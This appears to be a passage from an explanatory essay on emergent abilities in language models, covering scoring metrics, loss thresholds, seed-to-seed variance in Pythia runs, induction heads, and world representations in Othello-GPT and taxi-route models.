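Partial credit can also give a high score to an answer that fails the hard part of a task. Neal's loop should have printed 6, 4, 3, and ChatGPT printed 5, 4, 3. Two of the three numbers are right, so a score based on edit distance would be fairly high. But the only hard part of the loop was working out which number to skip, and ChatGPT got that wrong. As models grow, such a score could rise smoothly because they guess the layout and likely numbers better, even if they get no better at following the loop. Exact match would miss gradual progress in either guessing or following the loop.

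### Thresholds that survive a smoother score

In a multiple-choice test the answer is a single letter, so N is 1 and the p^N argument does not apply. Wei and colleagues had raised this point in 2022. They recognized that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, but considered this an incomplete explanation at best because scores on many classification tasks also jumped.

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the jumps to a different feature of the scoring. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from no credit to full credit. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the total score jumps. The researchers re-scored LaMDA with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The jumps disappeared on the tasks they examined.

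Yet a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the answers. Suppose each question has four options. A model that puts all its probability on one option at random scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 0.25 always scores 0.75. Moving from the first to the second would look like steady progress on a chart, though both models are guessing. Wei and colleagues had found a similar pattern in three multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench. As the smaller models grew, their probabilities became less extreme, so the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together. These averages diverged only at the size where accuracy began to rise.

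Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used this baseline to test the objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, drawn from the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 sets of questions. Plotted against pretraining loss, the three models' results fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer performed like a larger one with the same loss.

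On eight of the tests, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability had the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but until the loss passed the threshold, it was no better than 0.75, the score of a model that gives all four options equal probability.

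This is good evidence that some thresholds do not come from the metric. The evidence is weaker for the mathematics problems, which Du and colleagues scored only by exact match, so p^N could still explain why those scores start out flat. The value of 2.2 has no general meaning, because the loss depends on the training text and on how a program divides it into tokens. The improvement starts at a definite point, but from there it is gradual rather than a sudden jump from failure to mastery.

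Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found a threshold on MMLU and on a test of common sense when they scored models by the probability of the correct answer. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that the dispute depends more on how one reads a metric against a baseline for the task than on whether the metric is continuous. Beyond benchmark scores, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

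Some tasks may be beyond a small model because it has too few layers. Wei and colleagues suggested that the number of layers needed to solve a problem might grow at least in proportion to its number of consecutive steps. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. Below that minimum the ability is absent, whatever metric is used. It is unclear whether ordinary benchmark tasks have such limits, because a model can spread the steps over many tokens by writing out intermediate results, such as a file's location after each of five moves.

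### Abilities that fine-tuning or examples bring out

Even a score at chance under a fair metric may say more about the prompt than about the model. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on particular tasks, meaning that they continued training them on a limited number of solved examples. Their models were versions of OpenLLaMA, a freely available family, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at various points in training. They described each curve with a simple formula:

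Score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score it gets by guessing, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A sets how steeply it rises after that. Fine-tuning raised E, so weaker models began to succeed, and fine-tuning on more examples raised it further. On MMLU and GSM8K, some models that scored at chance with an ordinary prompt did clearly better after fine-tuning.

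The shift was regular enough for Snell and colleagues to predict the loss at which larger models would begin to succeed. Using only models with 3 billion parameters, they fitted a curve for how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, then extended it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual one. For MMLU and GSM8K, the method worked from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach the threshold, and for the other two tests with about half. This weakens the claim that emergence is unpredictable, although developers increase computation by much more than a factor of four.

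Fine-tuning might bring out an ability the model already has, or it might speed up the learning of an ability that more pretraining would have produced later. Snell and colleagues leave open which of these happens. They did find that part of the gain can be trivial, because a fine-tuned model learns which answers are common. Always giving the most frequent answer from the GSM8K training problems gets 2.6% of the test problems right.

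The same uncertainty applies to terminals. If a small pretrained model failed at Neal's commands, a researcher could fine-tune it on shell sessions before concluding that it lacked the ability. If the model then succeeded, the researcher would still have to find out how much of the skill came from the new examples. The model would be less likely to learn the shell from scratch with a few hundred sessions than with the million examples that Ragsdale and Boppana used.

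According to a summary by Krakauer and colleagues, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) attribute supposedly emergent abilities largely to in-context learning, the use of examples in a prompt. Larger models do this better, and they also gain more from post-training on instructions. On this view, jumps on several unrelated tests could all result from a predictable improvement in identifying the task from the prompt. A small model might have the knowledge to answer but fail to recognise the task.

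The apparent minimum size for following instructions fell as training methods improved. Wei and colleagues report an early experiment in which training on instructions hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Soon afterwards, other researchers got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model that people rated above much larger ones. ChatGPT was trained on both instructions and human feedback, so the fact that it followed Degrave's instruction is poor evidence that acting as a terminal requires a model of its size.

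### Rival definitions of emergence

Some recent work, such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still defines emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly with scale, although that paper notes that others contest this. Du and colleagues leave size out and call an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This allows for small models that catch up with larger ones by training on more text. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, for example, beats the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, which is a problem for any definition based on size alone. But Du and colleagues' definition still relies entirely on test scores.

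Krakauer and colleagues take their demand for evidence from inside the network from physics, where emergence means that a new and much shorter description of a system is enough to predict what it does. To predict how water flows through a pipe, for example, an engineer needs its pressure and velocity but can ignore the individual molecules. They list five signs of emergence, at least some of which should be present:

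- As the system grows, its parts organise in a new way that allows a simpler description.
- It goes through a rapid change, like a phase transition, that calls for a new description.
- It forms compressed internal representations and uses them.
- It develops a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
- It can use what it learned on one task to solve different ones.

A benchmark jump is weak evidence for any of these. Water freezes as a single quantity, temperature, falls, whereas a larger language model typically differs from a smaller one in billions of parameters and often in its training text. Training also adjusts each parameter individually, so a skill may be closer to something engineered than to a pattern that arises from many simple parts. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program whose performance jumps when someone adds the final loop it needs to work,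 even though nothing has emerged.

Krakauer and colleagues criticised a survey by Berti and colleagues for neglecting this idea, and Berti and colleagues have since adopted it as their standard. They ask whether a compact mechanism inside the network accompanies the ability, whether changing that mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether the mechanism alone can explain the behaviour, without reference to individual parameters. Most of the 137 emergent abilities in Wei's list have never been tested this way.

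The stricter definition is less useful to someone who wants to know what the next model will be able to do. A developer worried about malicious software has reason to care about a jump in a model's ability to write it, even if that ability comes from a clumsy collection of special cases. But the definition does require the right kind of evidence for explaining how a model imitates a terminal. Besides a successful probe and intervention, it requires that a small set of variables, such as the current directory and the name and contents of each file, be enough to predict what the model prints next.

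## The same model trained from ten random starts

Each point on the benchmark curves for GPT-3, LaMDA and the other families comes from a single training run. If some runs learn a task and others don't, a jump in such a curve may be partly due to luck.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The models belong to Pythia, an openly released family trained only to predict the next token, on about 300 billion tokens of English text. Most of the runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added nine to the existing one at each size. Each run has its own random seed, which sets both the starting parameters and the order of the documents. Models of all sizes process the same amount of text.

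### When each run learns to repeat

In the main test, the prompt contains a string and then the same string again without its last token. Baherwani and colleagues abbreviate their example as "1 ... 9 1 ... 8", and the model must continue with 9. They define the point of emergence as the first training step at which the correct token is the most probable one:

Point of emergence = the smallest t for which p_t(y* | x) is higher than p_t(y | x) for every other token y

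Here x is the prompt, y* is the correct token and p_t is the model's probability after t steps. Each run has 154 saved checkpoints, so the researchers took the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it.

At the smaller sizes, some runs learned the task and others still failed at the end of training. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but runs of the same size learned it at very different points in training.

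Whether a small Pythia model has this ability therefore depends on the run. At the larger sizes, ten successes out of ten don't show that every run would succeed. If a quarter of all possible runs failed, ten in a row would still succeed about one time in 18. The test also uses only one prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues compared several copying prompts at 410 million parameters, they kept only the seven of ten runs that solved all of them. And if the digits in their example are in counting order, as the abbreviation suggests, a model could reach 9 by counting instead of copying. The evidence for copying therefore has to come from what happens inside the models.

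### How two attention heads copy text

An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own attention pattern. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers can together continue a repeated string. In the digit example they would work as follows:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds to each token's activations some information about the token before it. The activations for the first 9 now indicate that it came after an 8.
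2. The prompt ends with 8. A copying head in a later layer, which researchers call an induction head, attends to the token whose activations indicate that it came after an 8. This is the first 9.
3. The copying head raises the probability of the token it attends to, so the model predicts 9.

The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues found such heads in models with two layers but not in models with one, because the second step needs the result of the first. When they switched the heads off in small models, the models used earlier text much less. For large models with all the usual components, they have only correlational evidence that these heads account for most of the models' use of earlier text.

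In the Pythia runs, the probability of the correct token stays very low for much of training, then rises sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Over the same interval, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly develop the previous-token and copying patterns. The jump is unlikely to be an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring, because the measure is the probability of a single token. Neighbouring checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of training. The change is therefore sudden compared with the whole of training, but it may still be gradual within the interval.

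### Putting later attention patterns into an earlier model

The heads and the ability could appear together without one causing the other. To test for a causal link, Baherwani and colleagues ran the prompt through the first successful checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern. Then they ran it through the last failing checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern with the recorded one and leaving everything else unchanged. They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by how much the replacement raised the probability of the correct token.

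Replacing the attention patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and replacing fewer had a weaker effect. So the failing model lacked the right attention patterns, but it could already use the right information once it attended to the right places.

The researchers chose the 16 heads because they helped on this prompt, so some improvement was to be expected. They also left out heads that increasingly attended to the first token of the text, a common pattern that is hard to interpret. Overlap between the top-16 lists for different copying prompts is better evidence that the heads do general work. For any two prompts, on average 23% of the heads in either list were in both, compared with about 5% for heads picked at random. Many of the heads still differed from prompt to prompt.

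Three other tasks gave similar results. One was to complete a word after seeing it earlier in the text ("atten-" and then "tion"), which even small models learned early. The others were to continue a numbered list and to work out which of two people in a sentence, John or Mary, receives something. Most runs with about 124 million parameters could not do this last task. In one that learned it, the jump came from correcting an existing pattern. An attention head had put much of its attention on John, the wrong name, and then moved most of it to Mary.

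### Learning a matrix one row at a time

In ordinary text nobody knows which attention pattern is the correct one, so Baherwani and colleagues also built a task where they did. Each example starts with 16 random bits, followed by 16 output bits. Every output bit depends on three of the first 16: it is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and 0 otherwise. In matrix form:

Output = A × input, modulo 2

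Each row of A contains three ones, which mark the three input bits that affect one output bit. The matrix stays the same throughout a run, and the model has to learn it from examples.

In this task, a model that uses only two of the three relevant bits still has a 50% chance of predicting the output, because the third bit can reverse the answer. The loss on that output therefore stays at ln 2, or about 0.69, until the model uses all three, and then it can fall to zero. In a model with one layer and eight heads, the total loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped in steps, each corresponding to one learned row. At one of these steps, two heads together shifted from nearly uniform attention to the correct positions for a single row. Models trained from different seeds learned the rows in different orders.

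One learned row lowers the average loss over the 16 output bits by only about 0.04. If a language model learns many thousands of skills this way, each with too small an effect to notice in the overall loss, that loss can fall smoothly while individual skills appear abruptly. Baherwani and colleagues think their results support this explanation.

The researchers then added a bonus to the attention scores for the correct positions. With eight relevant bits per row, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model with the bonus finished learning in under 1,000, so the hard part was finding where to attend. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight, which helps explain why rows with about half the bits relevant were the hardest.

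The length of the input matters too. With 32 input bits, models mostly failed unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them, even though there are only 496 ways to choose two bits out of 32, fewer than the 560 possible choices in the task that models could learn. In another task, models took longer to start learning when the states were larger, although the relevant cells were always next to each other in the previous state. More heads helped in both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so a model with more heads is likely to find one sooner. This may be why larger Pythia models learn to copy earlier, but the patterns in these artificial tasks depend on position, whereas a copying head has to find its target by content.

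Some internal structure develops without a jump. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small models on symbols from a random process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol well, a model has to estimate how likely each hidden state is. Probes could recover these estimates from the activations, and the probes' error fell smoothly over most of training. A smooth curve is less surprising here because an estimate can improve slightly, whereas finding two of the three right bits helps no more than finding none.

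### Runs in two groups, and what an average does to them

Ten runs are too few to show how scores are distributed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one low and one high, with few runs between them. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring (exact match) with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so the scoring method can't be the whole reason for the split.

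When runs fall into two groups, the choice of summary affects the shape of the curve. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed run scores 0%, and that someone trains 20 models at each of six sizes:

| Size | Successful runs out of 20 | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 27% | 0% |
| 3 | 9 | 41% | 0% |
| 4 | 11 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 14 | 63% | 90% |
| 6 | 18 | 81% | 90% |

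The mean rises steadily, which hides that no individual model scores 50%. The median jumps from 0% to 90% between the third and fourth sizes, although only two more runs succeeded. A chart with one run per size will jump at the first size where the run happens to succeed. Averaging two or three runs doesn't solve the problem, because a single extra success raises the mean by 45 or 30 points, which can create a jump by itself.

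The addition results followed this pattern, with the most common score jumping at a particular size while the mean and the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually. But there was also a real threshold, because the high-scoring group appeared abruptly at three layers (or at two heads per layer, when the researchers varied width instead), well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the task. A chart of single runs is likely to put it too high, at the size where success becomes common.

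Averages can mislead in other ways. In a counting task, mean accuracy fell and then rose as the models became wider. The dip came from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded, while the successful runs improved throughout. In a test of English grammar, models had to turn statements into questions by moving the right verb to the front. Three-layer models scored around 70% because they applied no rule consistently. Six-layer models could have the same mean even though most scored 100%, because some consistently applied the wrong rule and scored 0%.

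Training large models hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead took two existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, the 80 runs of the smaller model split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so a score near zero means that the model wasn't producing valid answers. The split was therefore mainly about answer format rather than knowledge. The runs also shared most of their starting parameters, which makes this weaker evidence than the experiments with models trained from scratch.

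Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia models of the same size trained from different random seeds usually end with similar average accuracy, but agree only moderately on individual questions. So a model's specific abilities can vary from run to run even when its benchmark average is stable.

### Why larger models keep rare skills

More heads may help a model find a pattern, but the model must also hold on to what it learns from examples that appear only now and then. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, first studied this in a simplified model with room for a limited number of features. They show that the best use of this room is to keep the features with the highest utility:

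Utility of a feature = frequency of its task × the reduction in that task's error from learning the feature

Suppose 99% of the training examples come from a common task and 1% from a rare one, and in both tasks the first feature is worth 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9 and so on. The rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.01. The common task's ninth feature has a utility of 0.99/81, or about 0.012, and its tenth has 0.0099. A model with room for only nine features will therefore use all of them for the common task, however long it trains, and only a model with room for at least ten will start to learn the rare one.

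During training, a small model learns something from each batch that contains the rare task. But it still makes errors on the common tasks, and the updates that reduce those errors overwrite what it has just learned, so it has to start over when the rare task next appears. A large model has already learned the common tasks well, so their updates are weak and more of the rare skill survives until the next example.

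To test this in language models, Huang and colleagues trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and inserted artificial tasks at controlled rates. One task was to compare two arbitrary tokens according to a hidden ranking. Only the larger models learned it when examples were rare. They could also compare pairs that the researchers had kept out of training, so they had not simply memorised answers. Models that received 100 examples every 100 batches did worse than models that received one example in every batch, though the total was the same.

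The researchers also measured how closely the updates from ordinary text matched the direction that would improve the comparison task. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 0 when two directions are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. It averaged 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters, with large swings between batches, and practically zero in one with a billion. This fits the overwriting explanation, but Huang and colleagues don't consider it complete, since larger models can also represent more and learn more from each example. If the explanation holds for the shell, model size should matter least for common commands such as `ls` and most for those that rarely appear in training text.

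### Forecasting when copying will appear

A copying head relies on a previous-token head, so the appearance of a previous-token head may signal that a copying head will form. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on 30 small two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds. The models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the previous-token head passed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier. The models passed this threshold in almost exactly the same order as they learned to copy. Training loss predicted the order equally well, but only a median of 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

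Howe then applied the rule, unchanged, to new models. The 300-step interval it predicted contained the actual onset of copying in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. But the rule failed on a language designed to test its weakness, where attending to the previous token was useful for reasons other than copying. Ten models that could not learn to copy still formed previous-token heads, so the rule wrongly predicted copying in all ten. Also requiring an early improvement in copying removed these false alarms. The fixed delay of 975 steps also failed when Howe changed the learning rate or the batch size. A proportional rule, in which copying appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the first sign appears, did better and passed a test on five new runs.

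Other evidence suggests that copying heads form at a time that hardly depends on model size. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training tokens N at which they appear:

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. Adding model size to the formula did not significantly improve its predictions. For Pythia's settings (B = 1,024 and C = 2,048), the formula predicts that copying heads form after roughly 0.8 billion tokens. In Pythia models of three sizes, Howe found that they formed between about 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, somewhat later than predicted but at the same checkpoint for every size.

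This seems to conflict with the finding that larger Pythia models learn the digit task earlier. The most likely explanation is that the two measurements concern different stages. The heads form within the first 1% of training, and even small models can soon complete a repeated word. Applying the skill reliably to a particular longer string can take much more training, and how much depends on the model's size and on luck. Small models may also lose some of what they have learned. In the Pythia model with 70 million parameters, Howe's score for the copying head fell from 0.93 to 0.36 later in training. Baherwani and colleagues saw no such reversals on their tasks.

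Such forecasts require knowing in advance which internal structure an ability depends on. Researchers had identified that structure for copying years earlier, but no one has identified one for imitating a terminal. A developer who trains one very large model also has no set of 30 runs from which to estimate the delay.

### From copying to printing a file

When a user stores a phrase in notes.txt and later prints the file with `cat`, the model has to reproduce the phrase exactly. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports two kinds of copying heads, one that copies individual tokens and one that copies whole words by their meaning. When the researchers switched off the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. A paraphrase would be an error in the output of `cat`, though it may be fine in conversation.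 ChatGPT's attempt to correct deliberate misspellings in a decoded string may have been a similar failure.

Copying heads could follow the simple copying rule that explains some of ChatGPT's answers to Neal. The largest Pythia model in these experiments has about one four-hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3, and all ten runs of a model less than half that size could already finish the repeated string. So if a small model failed at Neal's commands, it would more likely be because it chose the wrong text to copy than because it couldn't copy text. After a user copies a file to a new name, for example, the model needs some way to link names to their current contents.

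## A model trained on lists of Othello moves

Nobody knows what a record of a file system would look like inside a language model, so it is hard to search for one. A board game is easier to study, because a short program can compute the exact position after every move, and a researcher can compare that position with the model's activations. Li, Hopkins and colleagues did this with Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022).

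In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, starting with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows where each disc was placed but not these colour changes, which can happen to the same disc several times. Similarly, when a user renames a directory in a terminal, every file inside it gets a new path, but the transcript does not list the new paths.

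### Legal moves without a board

Othello-GPT, the network that Li and colleagues trained, has eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Nothing in its input indicated that C4 is next to B4, or that there was a board at all. One version learned from about 112,000 championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. Both were trained only to predict the next move.

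The researchers then checked, at each step of games the network had not seen, whether its most probable next move was legal. An untrained copy of the network chose an illegal move 93.29% of the time. The version trained on championship games chose one 5.17% of the time, and the version trained on random games 0.01%.

To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues made another training set of 20 million games that left out every game starting at C5. C5 is one of four possible first moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on this set still had an error rate of only 0.02%. It can't have recalled whole games from the missing quarter, but it could have learned rules about small parts of the board, since the same local arrangements of discs occur whatever the first move was.

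### Reading the board and changing it

The next step was to train probes that classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than their roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer of computation got as few as 1.7% wrong on the version trained on random games, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. On the championship version, their lowest error was 9.4%.

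A probe can tell occupied squares from empty ones without a model of the game, because a square outside the centre is occupied if its token appears in the move list. Identifying a disc's colour is the harder test, because the colour depends on all the later moves that might have flipped the disc.

Li and colleagues changed this information to find out whether the network uses it. They gave Othello-GPT part of a game, picked one square, and adjusted the activations for the latest move in small steps until the probe classified the square as a different colour. A change in a single layer did not last, because later layers also draw on the unchanged activations for earlier moves and can restore the old colour. The researchers therefore repeated the adjustment in each layer from the fourth onwards.

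If the altered board had nine legal moves, for example, they took the network's nine most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. Each wrong move counts twice, so 0.12 amounts to about six wrong moves in 100 boards. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, so the network cannot have learned from its training data which moves usually follow it. The average for these boards was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

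### Why "mine" and "yours" work better than black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of labelling it black or white. The accuracy of the linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game is right 61.8% of the time.

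The two sets of labels contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. For an occupied square, let s be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then, with 1 for black and −1 for white:

Colour of the disc = s × t

A linear probe can add s and t with any weights, but it can't multiply them. If the network stores s, a linear probe for colour can recognise empty squares but can't tell black from white, because "mine" means black on half the turns and white on the other half. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that the placement of discs alone explains the linear black-and-white probe's score. In the same analysis, the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 0.986, which closes 92% of the gap between a simple baseline and the best possible score.

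Storing squares as "mine" and "yours" lets Othello-GPT apply the same computation on every turn, because the rule for legal moves is then identical for both players. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's.

The network contained the information, but the first linear probes missed it because of the labels the researchers had chosen. A probe for a terminal could fail in the same way if, for example, it looked for a file's full path but the model stored the path relative to the current directory. The simpler probe also weakens the objection in *Agentic Large Language Models* that the original experiment's nonlinear probe may have computed the board itself.

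Linear coding makes interventions simpler too. To turn an opponent's disc into one's own, the researchers added a single direction to the activations in every layer:

New activations = old activations + α × direction for "mine" on that square

Here α sets the strength of the change. The intervention gave 0.10 errors per board, compared with 2.72 without it. Erasing a disc by adding the direction for "empty" gave 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

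*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) repeated these experiments on networks trained on two games at once. One network learned ordinary Othello and a variant in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Directions from a probe for the ordinary game changed the network's moves in the variant almost as well as directions from the variant's own probe. In another test, the two games had the same rules but used the same tokens for different squares. The two sets of probe directions looked unrelated until the researchers rotated one set as a whole. Their similarity was then 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomised directions. The network had thus learned the same board structure for both games.

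These results are hard to explain if a model can learn only which tokens tend to follow which. Next-token training gave Othello-GPT a representation of the board, which its training data never stated, and that representation affects its output. How the network works out the board is a separate question with a less tidy answer.

### Many narrow rules

A person follows a game by updating the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this, because a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. The network finishes working out the board after one move in a late layer, and the early layers that process the next move can't use the result.

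*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a July 2024 report by jylin04 and colleagues, argues that the network instead combines many rules, each for a small part of the board. For example, if the opponent has just played on A4 and the neighbouring squares B4 and C4 are occupied, the network raises its estimate that the opponent holds B4, C4 and D4. This is often right, because a new disc tends to trap the discs next to it. When it is wrong, other rules correct the estimate in later layers.

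The model takes the same approach to choosing moves. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a particular move legal. In three of the later layers, the researchers found individual units, or neurons, that recognised 75.2% of these arrangements almost perfectly. Each of these neurons handled a single move. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which is useful because corners are out of reach in the first few moves and more likely to be legal near the end.

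Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested how much of the network such rules explain by predicting each neuron's activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the layer where this worked best, the questions explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then switched off neurons that respond to a particular line of discs. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of the move that this line makes legal fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different line made the same move legal. This suggests that the neurons have specific roles, but that the network usually has other ways to predict the move.

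Some of those other mechanisms don't work as separate local rules. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work by Maar, who found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board. The 2024 report also allows that a single compact algorithm might exist alongside the rules it describes.

Nanda and colleagues had seen another sign that the network mixed methods. They compared the layer where it first had the whole board right with the layer where it first had all the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes right in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. With few empty squares left, the network may be able to find the legal moves without computing the colour of every disc. But changing the network's internal board in late positions still changed the moves as predicted, with 0.11 errors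 on average, so the network was still using the board.

The network could therefore have both a collection of rules and an internal board, since it may use the rules to compute the board. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* added that even a tidy program for finding legal moves performs a long series of local checks when it runs. A transformer does many of these checks at the same time, so they look like unrelated rules. It matters more whether the rules together produce a board that stays consistent in unusual positions.

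### Taxi routes and an impossible map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests for this kind of consistency that need only a model's outputs. The paper first shows why a high share of legal next steps can be misleading. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random doesn't track the position, but more than 99% of its moves are legal because the columns are rarely full.

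Their tests compare two histories instead. The model should allow the same continuations after both histories if they lead to the same situation, and recognise continuations that are possible in only one of the situations if they differ. In a terminal, creating `b.txt` directly leaves the same file as creating `a.txt` and renaming it to `b.txt`, so every later command that depends only on the file's name and contents should give the same result.

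The main experiment used taxi trips in Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting intersection, a destination and a list of compass directions. Some models learned from shortest routes, others from shortest routes on maps with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and others from random walks through the city. The researchers applied the same tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT.

| Training data | Legal next steps | Same situation, same continuations | Different situations told apart |
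|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Routes with simulated traffic | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks through the city | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Championship Othello | About 95% | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Random Othello games | 99.99% | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A perfect model would score 1 in the last two columns. The taxi models were also good at their task, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest. Probes could read the current intersection from the models' activations with an accuracy of 91% or more. High probe accuracy can be misleading, because a model can encode its location and still be inconsistent about where it can go next.

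Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from each model's routes, adding imaginary streets only when real ones could not account for a route. The random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they instead added random mistakes to correct routes, at the same rate as the model's, the reconstructed map looked much more like Manhattan. So random mistakes in following a correct map don't alone explain the model's errors.

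These inconsistencies made the shortest-route model worse at handling unexpected turns. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell below 10%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced.

The test for identical continuations is strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one history, and the model failed if it gave any turn in them a probability of 1% or less after the other history. When they looked only one turn ahead, the random-walk model scored 100% instead of 50%. The shortest-route model's low scores may also partly reflect its training, which taught it to avoid legal turns that lead away from the destination. The random-walk model is therefore the fairer test of whether a model learns the map, and its result is mixed.

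The Othello results show how much the training data matter. The network trained on random games passed both tests, and its games stayed almost entirely legal when the researchers replaced half its moves. When they replaced 10% of the championship version's moves, only about one game in 20 was legal throughout. That version had the same architecture but was trained on fewer and less varied games.

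### Orbits and a different kind of world model

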